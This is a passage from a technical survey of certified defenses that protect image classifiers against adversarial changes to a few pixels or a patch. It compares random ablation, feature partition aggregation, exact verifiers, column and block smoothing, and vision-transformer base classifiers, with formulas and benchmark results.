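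The MNIST baseline is 10 pixels rather than the 8 that Levine and Feizi reported because it uses Jia and colleagues' version of random ablation. Most of the increase probably comes from taking the runner-up's votes into account, which makes a smaller k worthwhile. The best median now occurs at k = 25, where certifying 10 pixels requires 77.8% of the votes under the 0.5 condition, but 70% is enough under the margin condition if no rival has more than 14%. Reducing k alone would not have produced this increase, because Levine and Feizi tried k = 20 and k = 30 with the 0.5 condition and got medians of only 3 and 7.

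In the comparison on tabular data, feature partition aggregation had the advantage of using gradient-boosted decision trees, which usually do well on tables. Random ablation had to use linear models because its training method generally does not work with trees. Feature partition aggregation still had larger medians and higher accuracy when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models too.

It also predicts much faster, because it runs each of its T models once, while Jia and colleagues' version of random ablation evaluates 100,000 ablations. The largest speed-up was about 3,100 times, on Weather. On images, it was 743 times faster for CIFAR-10 (7.3 milliseconds against 5.4 seconds) and 235 times faster for MNIST. Training on images takes about ten times as long on a single machine at the settings with the best medians, although the models can be trained in parallel.

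Unlike random ablation, feature partition aggregation protects against an attacker who has tampered with the training data, because it trains each model only on its own subset of the features. An attacker who controls r features can change them in every training example and in the test input, and still affect only r models. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which one compromised sensor corrupts the same column of every record. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 41% of test images against an attacker who controls 25 pixel positions, or 1.25 million pixels across the 50,000 training images. The main guarantee assumes the training labels are intact. It also gives no useful protection against someone who replaces a few whole training images, because that changes every feature.

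### Proving an ordinary network robust

Exact verifiers analyze the weights of the unmodified network to determine whether changing t pixels of a given image can change its classification. Given enough time, they return either a proof that this is impossible or an altered image that the network classifies differently.

Verification is difficult because there are so many pixel sets. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of 4 pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of 5 and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of 6. But if a verifier can prove that a network's answer stays the same whatever values 30 particular pixels take, that proof covers every set of 4 chosen from those 30.

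A *covering design* is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, seven blocks of three cover all 21 pairs of seven points: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. With larger blocks, the verifier needs fewer proofs, but each proof is harder because more pixels can vary at once. If a proof fails, the verifier splits the block into smaller blocks that still cover all its sets of t pixels. For a block of only t pixels, it can use a slow but exact solver.

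Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, built a verifier, CoVerD, on this principle. They take coverings with very few blocks from finite geometry, which exist only for certain numbers of points, and delete points until there is one for each pixel in the image. The remaining blocks vary in size but still cover every pixel set of the required size.

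In one 4-pixel run on MNIST, CoVerD chose a covering with 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels each. Another covering had fewer than half as many blocks, averaging 41 pixels, but in test samples, proofs succeeded for only 66% of blocks of that size, compared with 94% at 34 pixels. The run took 23.5 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, at 4 pixels and 5.1 times as fast at 5. It also completed some 6-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

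CoVerD's proofs allow all the pixels in a block to change at once, which is more than the attacker can do. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes part of this excess. Fast verifiers bound each neuron's value above and below by linear functions of the input, then find the highest and lowest values those functions can take. Suppose the lower function equals 3.95 on the clean image, and three pixels could lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The lower bound is −12 if all three can change, but 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 if only two can.

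The general rule is to add up only the t largest effects. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that this gives the exact minimum of the linear function over the convex hull of the permitted images, the smallest convex shape containing them all. They extended this existing rule to color images and combined it with CoVerD's blocks. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. For one MNIST image and 5 changed pixels, CoVerD reached its five-hour limit, while the new version finished in about 73 minutes.

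The improved bounds still need the blocks. When applied to a whole image with just one changed pixel, they proved 94 of 97 robust cases for a fully connected MNIST network but none for the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that a block contain every changed pixel. Its verifier can start with cases such as "this pixel changes, and so do any four others". On MNIST, 784 such cases cover every 5-pixel attack. Most pixels have little influence on the answer, so requiring the attacker to change one of them uses up part of the attacker's budget and tightens the bound. If the proof still fails, FocusBranch requires a second specific pixel to change, and so on. It first tries sample cases to estimate whether this approach or a covering design will be faster.

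Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They left out images for which they already knew a successful attack. With a limit of 30 minutes per image for most networks, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining cases at 3 pixels, 98.8% at 4, 86.6% at 5 and 57% at 6. At 5 pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases, while CoVerD proved 375 with the convex-hull bounds and 100 in its original form. Successful 5-pixel proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four H100 GPUs.

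Part of the gain comes from processing many cases at once on the GPU, which the convex-hull version of CoVerD cannot do. This explains much of the improvement on convolutional networks, because fixing only some of the pixels rarely helps FocusBranch there. For the largest network, Deng and colleagues tested only 3-pixel changes on ten MNIST images. FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 candidate cases, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

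### Choosing a method

| | Random ablation | Feature partition aggregation | Exact verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | One network, on ablated images | One model per group of features | None |
| Largest images tested | ImageNet, 50,176 pixels | CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels | CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels |
| Changed pixels | Median of 10 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 16 on ImageNet | Median of 12 on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 | Up to 6 on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 |
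| Time per certificate | 0.7 to 5.4 seconds on small images | 3 to 7 milliseconds | Seconds to hours |
| Guarantee | Holds with probability 1 − α | Exact | Exact |

If retraining is not allowed, only an exact verifier can help, of the three methods, and both the network and the number of changed pixels have to be small. FocusBranch is the natural first choice because it outperformed both versions of CoVerD. Verification doesn't change the network's speed or clean accuracy, but it can only confirm robustness the network already has. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the CIFAR-10 network classified 9 of 10 images correctly. Attacks that changed at most 3 pixels were already known for 4 of those 9, and FocusBranch proved 4 of the other 5 robust. In Jia and colleagues' tests, random ablation certified 69.0% of 500 CIFAR-10 images against 3 changed pixels, but it considerably reduced clean accuracy.

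Of the three methods, only random ablation has published results in these comparisons for photographs of ImageNet size. Feature partition aggregation would require training dozens or hundreds of ImageNet networks, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that certified defenses against poisoned data have not been used on the full ImageNet because training them takes too much computation.

Feature partition aggregation with the run-off gives the largest certificates and the fastest predictions for small images when retraining is possible and the attacker may change more than about six pixels. The settings with the largest median certificates lose a lot of clean accuracy, so the defender should choose the number of models for the attack size that matters. The method is also the best choice for tabular data, especially when the columns come from different suppliers or sensors and one of those sources might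 be compromised during training.

None of these methods uses the fact that the changed pixels may all be close together. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, feature partition aggregation certified 41.0% of images and random ablation 36.4%, while derandomized smoothing, which is designed for patches, certified 57.7%.

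## Certifying against a patch by voting over every column or block

Random ablation certifies at most 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch, because its proof has to cover every possible set of 25 changed pixels. Levine and Feizi reached 57.58% in 2020 with derandomized smoothing, in which each ablation keeps one vertical band or one square of the image.

### Why the retained pixels should be adjacent

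In the earlier example of an 8 × 8 image, a 3 × 3 patch can affect 46.3% of the votes if each ablation keeps four random pixels, but only 25% if it keeps a 2 × 2 block. The percentage is lower for blocks because adjacent pixels tend to fall inside or outside the patch together, while each random pixel adds another chance of landing on it.

The difference is much larger on real images. On CIFAR-10, a column 4 pixels wide contains 128 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch overlaps a quarter of these columns. If each ablation kept 128 randomly chosen pixels instead, about 97% of the ablations would contain part of the patch. Lowering that share to a quarter would mean keeping only 11 pixels, so the base classifier would see far less of the image.

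### Counting the votes a patch can reach

Suppose the patch is m × m pixels and each ablation keeps a column s pixels wide. An image w pixels wide has w such ablations, one for each horizontal position. A column that would run past the right edge wraps around to the left edge, so every pixel appears in exactly s ablations.

If the patch covers pixel columns i to i + m − 1, a retained column overlaps it when its left edge lies anywhere from i − s + 1 to i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 positions, so for column smoothing

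Δ = m + s − 1.

In block smoothing, each ablation keeps an s × s square, and an image h pixels high has h × w of them. A block touches the patch only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. There are m + s − 1 suitable positions in each direction, so for block smoothing

Δ = (m + s − 1)².

Both values of Δ are counts of ablations. Now let n_c(x) be the number of votes for label c on image x. The labels are numbered, and in a tie the smoothed classifier returns the one with the lower number. Levine and Feizi proved that no m × m patch can change the prediction c if, for every other label c′,

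n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2Δ + t,

where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

The proof is the usual counting argument, extended to handle ties. For any image x′ that differs from x only inside one m × m patch, the lead of c over c′ shrinks by at most 2Δ, so it is still at least t. If t is 0, c at worst ties with c′ and wins the tie. If t is 1, c is at least one vote ahead. This holds for every rival c′, so the classifier also returns c for x′.

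On CIFAR-10, with m = 5 and s = 4, the patch can affect 8 of the 32 votes. To be certified, the winner needs a margin of at least 16 votes, or 17 if the runner-up would win a tie. A 24–8 vote is enough if the winner would win a tie. A winner with only 19 votes also qualifies if no rival has more than 2.

For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used columns 25 pixels wide and patches of 42 × 42 pixels. Such a patch can affect 66 of the 299 votes, so the winning class needs a margin of 132, about 44% of the total. Once m + s − 1 exceeds half the width of the image, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction.

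### Why an exact count certifies more images

To measure the benefit of counting every vote, Levine and Feizi ran column smoothing with 10,000 random samples per image, estimating the winning class's share of the votes at 95% confidence. At the best column width for each method, the sampled version certified 50.38% of CIFAR-10 validation images, while the exact count, which needs only 32 runs of the network per image, certified 57.36%.

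Sampling error probably accounts for little of this seven-point gain. With 10,000 draws, a share near 75% is known to within about one percentage point, which is less than the 3.1% that one vote out of 32 represents. The sampled version also uses the 0.5 condition, whereas an exact count gives the defender every rival's total, so the defender can use the margin condition. At s = 4, the 0.5 condition requires 25 of the 32 votes, so it would reject the 19-vote winner above.

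### Letting an ablation cast no vote, or several

An exact count also allows a more flexible vote. Levine and Feizi let each ablation vote for every label to which the network gives a probability of at least θ. With θ = 0.3, an ablation can vote for up to three labels, or for none if no label reaches 0.3. The proof still works because a single ablation can change any label's total by at most one.

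Letting the network abstain raised the best certified accuracy on MNIST validation images from 22.20% to 53.22%. Many narrow strips of a digit image are entirely black, and a network that must always answer gives them all an arbitrary label. Suppose 10 of the 28 columns of a handwritten "7" are blank, and the network labels every blank column "1". Even if it labels the other 18 columns "7", the margin is only 8, while a 5 × 5 patch and 2-pixel columns require a margin of at least 12. If the network abstains on the blank columns, the margin is 18.

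On CIFAR-10, the threshold raised certified accuracy only from 57.36% to 58.08%, perhaps because almost any strip of a photograph contains some information. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tried four thresholds and certified between 12.0% and 14.5% of validation images, the most at θ = 0.2. They expected allowing votes for several labels to help when there are many classes, because the correct label may often be among the network's top few without being first.

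### Columns, rows and blocks

A wider column makes the base classifier more accurate but lets the attacker affect more votes, as keeping more pixels does in random ablation. The table shows some of the settings that Levine and Feizi tried against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 validation images. The column results use θ = 0.3, and the block results use one vote per ablation, which worked best for blocks.

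| Each ablation keeps | Votes a patch can reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column, s = 1 | 15.6% | 72.58% | 50.94% |
| Column, s = 4 | 25.0% | 84.04% | 58.08% |
| Column, s = 8 | 37.5% | 90.68% | 52.90% |
| Column, s = 11 | 46.9% | 92.26% | 45.12% |
| Block, s = 8 | 14.1% | 74.24% | 50.68% |
| Block, s = 12 | 25.0% | 86.38% | 56.08% |
| Block, s = 15 | 35.3% | 90.92% | 53.44% |
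| Block, s = 18 | 47.3% | 93.44% | 33.98% |

The sweep stops at 11 for columns and 18 for blocks because at larger sizes the attacker can reach half the votes or more.

A patch can affect 25% of the votes with either the best column or the best block, and the two contain similar numbers of pixels (128 and 144). The block gives higher clean accuracy, but the column certifies two percentage points more of the images, possibly because a full-height column usually crosses the object, while many blocks contain only background. Scattered wrong votes from those blocks would rarely change the winner, but they would reduce its margin.

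Columns are also much faster to evaluate. Classifying and certifying 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU took 31 seconds with columns and 851 seconds with blocks, because each image has 32 columns and 1,024 blocks.

The best column width did not seem to depend on patch size on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, so a defender can train one network and use it against a range of patch sizes. But in random ablation, the best number of pixels to keep depends strongly on the size of the attack.

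The shape of the ablation matters more on MNIST. These are the best results for each shape against 5 × 5 patches, again on validation images:

| Each ablation keeps | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One column, s = 2 | 96.78% | 53.22% |
| One row, s = 2 | 93.92% | 45.32% |
| One block, s = 8 | 96.04% | 44.04% |
| Two blocks, s = 4 | 92.32% | 43.40% |
| Two columns, s = 1 | 96.50% | 39.18% |

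Levine and Feizi tried several pieces at once because separate parts of an image might together be more informative than one contiguous part. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they took the pieces from a fixed grid. If the grid has N pieces, the patch touches at most q of them, and each ablation keeps r, then

Δ = C(N, r) − C(N − q, r).

Two separate one-pixel columns contain as many pixels as one two-pixel column, but a patch is more likely to overlap at least one of them. With N = 28, q = 5 and r = 2, the patch can overlap 125 of the 378 ablations, or 33.1%, compared with 21.4% for a single two-pixel column.

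Randomized cropping is closely related to block smoothing. In *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) classify random crops of the image separately and return the majority label. As in block smoothing, the certificate relies on a limit to what the patch can influence. They reported higher certified accuracy and faster predictions than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found the method particularly effective against patches that undergo realistic transformations, such as the changes in angle and scale when a camera photographs a physical sticker.

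### Comparison with interval bounds

The first certified defense against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, calculates, without ablations, how much a patch could change the output of a network that takes the whole image as input.

For one patch position, each pixel inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its actual value. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the center of the output range is W times the center of the input range, plus b. The half-width of the output range is |W| times the half-width of the input range, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the bottom of the correct label's score range is above the top of every other label's range, no patch at that position can change the answer. The verifier repeats the calculation for every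 position, or 784 times for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation treats each value separately. If two neurons equal the same unknown pixel, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the final ranges narrow.

They estimated that doing this for every patch position would take almost 15 days for their larger network. They instead trained that network on a few positions per image, chosen either at random or by a second network that predicts where a patch would do the most damage. The larger network certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 22.0% for smaller networks trained on every position. The verifier still checked every position at test time, so the certificates remained valid.

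The table compares the results on test images, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| | Interval bounds | Column smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 patch | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.44% (96.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.58% (83.82%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 patch | no result | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Interval bounds certify 8 percentage points more images than column smoothing on MNIST, although their clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. A small network can classify a whole digit well, but a 2-pixel strip could often belong to several digits. Photographs need larger networks, for which interval bounds work less well, and column smoothing has much higher clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Column smoothing also trained faster, taking 1.0 GPU-hours instead of 8.4 on MNIST and 2.5 instead of 15.4 on CIFAR-10.

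The comparison comes out the same way for scattered pixels. Chiang and colleagues adapted their bounds to L0 attacks by adding up only the largest weights in the first layer, one for each pixel the attacker may change. Against 10 changed pixels on MNIST, they certified 86.8% of images, compared with 29.2% for random ablation. On CIFAR-10, they certified 25.6%, compared with 45.0% for random ablation. Part of the MNIST gap arises because they used the random ablation model with the largest median certificate. That model cannot certify an image against more than 11 changed pixels even with a unanimous vote, and one that keeps fewer pixels would have certified more images against 10.

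Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, so this comparison had no other certified defense to set against column smoothing on that dataset. Column smoothing could certify fewer than a third of the images it classified correctly. Salman and colleagues reported that it reduced standard accuracy by 30% and made predictions about a hundred times slower. Transformer base classifiers have since improved the accuracy, and evaluating only evenly spaced columns reduces the computation.

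### Checking each patch position separately

The margin condition assumes that every vote the patch touches belonged to the winner. The defender knows how each ablation voted, however, and can test that assumption for every possible patch position. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* gives a condition that does so. For every position and every rival label, it requires that

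(winner's untouched votes) − (rival's untouched votes) > (number of touched ablations).

In a hypothetical example, an image has 15 ablations in a row, and a patch can touch any 3 adjacent ones. The votes repeat the pattern "dog", "dog", "cat", so "dog" leads 10 to 5. This margin of 5 fails the general condition, which requires a margin of more than 6. But any 3 adjacent ablations contain two votes for "dog" and one for "cat", so a patch can switch at most two votes from "dog" to "cat". "Dog" would still win 8 to 7, so the defender can certify the image.

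The separate check never certifies fewer images than the general condition, but it gains nothing if some patch position touches Δ votes that all belong to the winner, because the worst case then occurs. This may explain why the gain is moderate. The 2021 paper reports that the separate check typically certified about 3 percentage points more images with the same network.

The extra computation is small. For columns, the defender can keep a running total of each label's votes and find the number inside any range with one subtraction. For blocks, the defender can use a summed-area table, which stores the total votes above and to the left of each position. Four values from the table give the total for any rectangle.

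*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) changes how the votes are added up. For each label, the defense finds the group of neighboring ablations that supports the label most strongly and ignores that group's votes. If a patch adds a lot of support for a wrong label in one place, the defense removes at least as much, so the patch cannot increase that label's total. In the worst case, however, the correct label loses votes both to the patch and to this removal.

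For column smoothing, this raised certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 from 56.2% to 57.7%. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 14.0% to 15.7% and clean accuracy fell from 44.4% to 43.6%.

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces MajorCert, which combines three smoothed classifiers, one each for rows, columns and blocks, and returns their majority label. For each patch position, MajorCert lists the labels that each classifier might return. If the majority label is the same for every combination of these labels, no patch at that position can change the answer.

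This can certify an image even when two of the classifiers have no certificate of their own. For example, a patch on the left could change only the column classifier's prediction, and a patch at the top only the row classifier's. Wherever the patch is, the other two classifiers still outvote the one it changes.

On CIFAR-10, MajorCert certified 57.8% of images against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 57.1% for a single classifier in the same experiments. Clean accuracy improved more, from 84.2% to 88.1%. The combination requires 1,088 network runs per image, almost all of them for the blocks, which is hard to justify by the 0.7-point gain in certified images alone.

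### Keeping the correct label on a short list

Patch certificates can also guarantee that the correct label stays among the top few labels. An attacker who captures 3 votes can add only 3 votes in total across all rival labels, but earlier methods compared the correct label with each rival separately and counted all 3 votes for every rival.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, remove this excess with a method called CostCert. Like the certificate of Jia and colleagues for scattered pixels, it makes the rivals share the captured votes. Let L be the number of labels on the list. For each patch position, CostCert works as follows:

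1. Discard the votes of all ablations that the patch touches, and count the remaining votes for each label.
2. Count the rivals that already have at least as many remaining votes as the correct label. If there are already L of them, the certificate fails.
3. Otherwise, select the next strongest rivals until there are L in total. Add up the votes that the newly selected ones need to draw level with the correct label.
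4. Compare this cost with Δ. If it is larger, the attacker cannot push the correct label off the list from this position.

The image receives a certificate if it passes at every position. Ties count against the correct label, so the certificate holds however the classifier breaks them.

The paper gives an example with 17 votes: 9 for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch touches 3 of the votes for "panda", which leaves 6, 4 and 4. The older check adds 3 votes to both "dog" and "cat", so each has 7 and "panda" could fall to third place. CostCert calculates that each rival needs 2 more votes to tie with "panda", or 4 in total. The attacker has only 3, so "panda" stays in the top two.

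For a list of one label, CostCert is the same as the separate check for each patch position. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet against 32 × 32 patches. All three methods use the same vision transformer and columns 19 pixels wide, so a patch can affect 50 of the 224 votes.

| Correct label provably stays in the | Separate comparison with each rival | PatchGuard | CostCert |
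|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| Top 2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Top 3 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Top 5 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

PatchGuard is still the best of the three when only the first label matters, although its mask reduces top-1 clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. CostCert leaves the predictions unchanged, so it does not affect clean accuracy. CostCert took 1,048 seconds to analyze the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set once the votes were available.

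The difference is greatest for very large patches. A 96 × 96 patch covers 18% of the image and can affect 114 of the 224 votes. Even if all 224 votes are for the correct label, the patch could leave it with 110 and give a single rival 114, so no top-1 certificate is possible. The older check allows all 999 other labels to have 114 votes at once, so it cannot even guarantee the correct label a place in the top 999. In CostCert's calculation, bringing two rivals level would take 220 votes, more than the 114 the patch can affect, so the correct label provably stays in the top two.

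Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet images with a unanimous correct vote of this kind. They also tested 96 × 96 patches with lists of 5 and 10 labels on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a collection of German traffic signs. CostCert certified 29.9% to 57.3% of the images, depending on the dataset and list length, while PatchGuard and the separate comparison certified none.

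## Choosing and training the network that reads the ablations

Replacing the network that classifies the ablated images has raised column smoothing's certified accuracy on ImageNet far more than better vote-counting methods, which have added a few percentage points. In 2021, Salman and colleagues used a vision transformer as the base classifier and kept the counting rule unchanged. They reported 38.3% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with Levine and Feizi's 13.9%.

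### Why accuracy on ablations matters

The proof holds for any base classifier, but a poor one rarely produces a large enough vote margin. On a 224-pixel image with columns 19 pixels wide, a 32 × 32 patch can affect 50 of the 224 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100. If one other class gets all the remaining votes, the winning class needs 163 votes, or 73%.

A correct label with 60% of the votes wins easily but may still fail this test. A more accurate base classifier therefore helps the correct label win on more images, and win by more on the images the classifier already got right. Salman and colleagues could certify only 36% of the images that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly when they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, compared with 55% when they used their largest transformer.

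### How a transformer reads a narrow strip

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each layer combines information from a small neighborhood, so the network needs several layers to combine information from the top and bottom of a column. The filters also process the removed area as if it were part of the picture.

A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image yields 196 squares. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. Each self-attention layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, using weights calculated from the tokens themselves. Distant parts of a column can therefore influence each other from the first layer. The network also accepts an incomplete set of tokens, so the defender can leave out every square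 that contains no retained pixels. A 19-pixel-wide column usually needs only 28 of the 196 tokens.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared how the two kinds of network handle missing content by removing 16 × 16 squares from ImageNet pictures. They blacked out the squares for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for a small transformer. With half the picture removed, the ResNet's answers shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares as an object. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still lists this robustness to missing content as an advantage of transformers.

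Those networks were trained on whole pictures, however, while column smoothing trains its base classifier on ablations. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on pictures with half the squares removed, the ResNet's predictions changed much less often, and the transformer behaved about as before. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also greatly reduced the problem by applying the mask to the network's intermediate layers, so that the network processes only the unmasked input. A transformer's advantage after training on ablations should therefore be smaller than the crossword puzzle example suggests.

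### Results with the same training for both kinds of network

Salman and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on ablations for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. Each time a training image came up, they kept only one randomly placed column 19 pixels wide. Fine-tuning took about two days on one V100 GPU for the largest network and a few hours for the smallest ones.

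They compared three transformers with convolutional networks of similar or larger size. The table gives their ImageNet results with 19-pixel columns, with certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches:

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy without the defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 5 million | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% |
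| ViT-S | 22 million | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% |

ViT-S certified more images than a convolutional network almost six times its size. ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on whole images but certified slightly fewer, so that accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network will classify columns.

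For CIFAR-10, the team enlarged the images to 224 × 224 to start from the same networks pretrained on ImageNet, because transformers are hard to train from scratch on so few images. The columns were 4 pixels wide at the original size. Against 4 × 4 patches, ViT-S certified 63.8% of images, compared with 59.0% for ResNet-50. ViT-B certified 67.6%, compared with 62.0% for Wide ResNet-101-2. ViT-B's clean accuracy was 90.8%.

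The gap of about five points between the two kinds of network is more reliable than the table's comparison with older defenses. The table lists 56.2% for Levine and Feizi's method and 57.7% for PatchGuard, but the PatchGuard paper gives those figures for larger, 5 × 5 patches.

### Widening the columns after training

The defender can also use a different column width at test time than in training. Salman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with the transformers they had trained on 19-pixel columns. Certified accuracy is again for 32 × 32 patches:

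| Column width at test time | Votes a patch can reach | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, certified | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 22.3% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 25 pixels | 25.0% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 71.1% | 38.8% |
| 37 pixels | 30.4% | 67.1% | 30.7% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

Widening the ablations from 19 to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered its certified accuracy by only 0.1. For certification, the winning class must now lead by more than 136 votes instead of 100, but the base classifier classifies enough additional ablations correctly to make up for it. The resulting clean accuracy is within 3 points of an undefended ResNet-50's.

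On CIFAR-10, the results were much like Levine and Feizi's. Columns 4 pixels wide worked best, and certified accuracy fell steeply as the columns widened. This is partly because each added pixel of width is a larger share of a small image. Widening the columns from 4 to 8 pixels raises the share of votes that a 5 × 5 patch can affect from 25% to 37.5%, a larger increase than across the whole ImageNet table. The CIFAR-10 networks may also gain less from a wider view, since they have only ten classes to tell apart.

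The defender can try several widths without retraining and measure clean and certified accuracy for each on held-out images. At ImageNet scale, a width near 37 pixels makes sense if clean accuracy matters most, and 25 pixels if certified accuracy does.

### How much of the gain comes from the architecture

The comparison at 19 pixels is somewhat unfair to the ResNet. Salman and colleagues also trained and tested ResNet-50 and ViT-S on columns of many widths from 1 to 67 pixels. The ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27% when they used 37-pixel columns for both training and testing. Widening the columns only at test time had raised it to 19.0%, so the gain depended on training with wider columns. The best ViT-S had a certified accuracy only 1.3 points higher than the one trained on 19-pixel columns.

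When each network uses its best column width, the transformer's lead shrinks from 13 points to 6, so more than half of the original lead came from a width that suited the transformer better. The architecture may not account for all of the remaining 6 points, because ViT-S was already 3.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on whole pictures before any training on ablations. A transformer does seem easier to use, since it works about as well with narrow training columns, which are quicker to process, as with wide ones.

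### Overfitting and other pitfalls

ResNets overfit badly to ablations. During training, their accuracy on new images falls while their accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Levine and Feizi had the same problem with random ablation on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet ResNet by nearly 10 points by using a checkpoint saved earlier in training. They used early stopping for all their ResNets.

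Much of the original method's apparent weakness came from training for too long. A defender should save checkpoints regularly and compare them on held-out images that are not used to report the final accuracy.

Salman and colleagues also dropped Levine and Feizi's extra color channels for marking removed pixels. They set removed pixels to zero in the ordinary three channels instead and got the same results, with an equally valid certificate. Zeros probably work here because column ablation leaves one large, obvious blank area, whereas random ablation requires the network to distinguish black pixels from missing ones at each isolated position. Keeping three channels also lets the defender load an existing network without changing its input layer.

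A 19-pixel column covers some tokens' squares only partly, and the defender must set the removed pixels in those squares to zero before passing them to the network. If the defender passed on the complete squares instead, the network would in effect receive a column 32 or 48 pixels wide. A patch could then influence more votes than the formula for Δ allows, and the certificates would be invalid.

### Training in stages: ECViT

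Fine-tuning asks a network that has learned from whole pictures to recognize objects from a narrow strip straight away. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, made the change more gradual. Their method, ECViT, trains the network in three stages, in which it must classify the picture and also reconstruct part of what is missing:

1. The network sees about 60% of the picture and reconstructs all of it.
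2. It sees a band covering 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%.
3. It sees only a column of the final width and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

For each square, the network predicts that square's code from a separate, already trained image encoder, rather than its pixels. After the three stages, the team fine-tuned the network on columns. Each stage, including the fine-tuning, took 30 epochs on ImageNet.

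ECViT also restricts self-attention to the tokens inside one column, so the network can process several columns in a single pass. Chen and colleagues argue that attending to the blank area harms accuracy. But Salman and colleagues found that dropping the fully masked tokens hardly changed accuracy, so most of ECViT's gain in accuracy probably comes from its training.

On ImageNet, the ViT-B version of ECViT with 37-pixel columns had a clean accuracy of 78.58% and a certified accuracy of 41.70% against 2% patches. Certified accuracy was 38.78% when training stopped after one stage and fine-tuning began from there, with the same total number of epochs, and 40.73% with two stages. On CIFAR-10, the full method certified 76.38% of images against 4 × 4 patches, compared with 70.78% for an ordinary ViT-B in the same experiments.

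The improvement is almost 10 points over Chen and colleagues' own ordinary ViT-B, which certified 31.88% of ImageNet images with 37-pixel columns, but 3.5 points over Salman and colleagues' ViT-B, which certified 38.2% at the same width. With 19-pixel columns, the two teams' ordinary ViT-Bs certified 28.71% and 38.3%. The teams used different optimizers, learning rates, training lengths and voting rules, and their results don't show which of these caused the gap.

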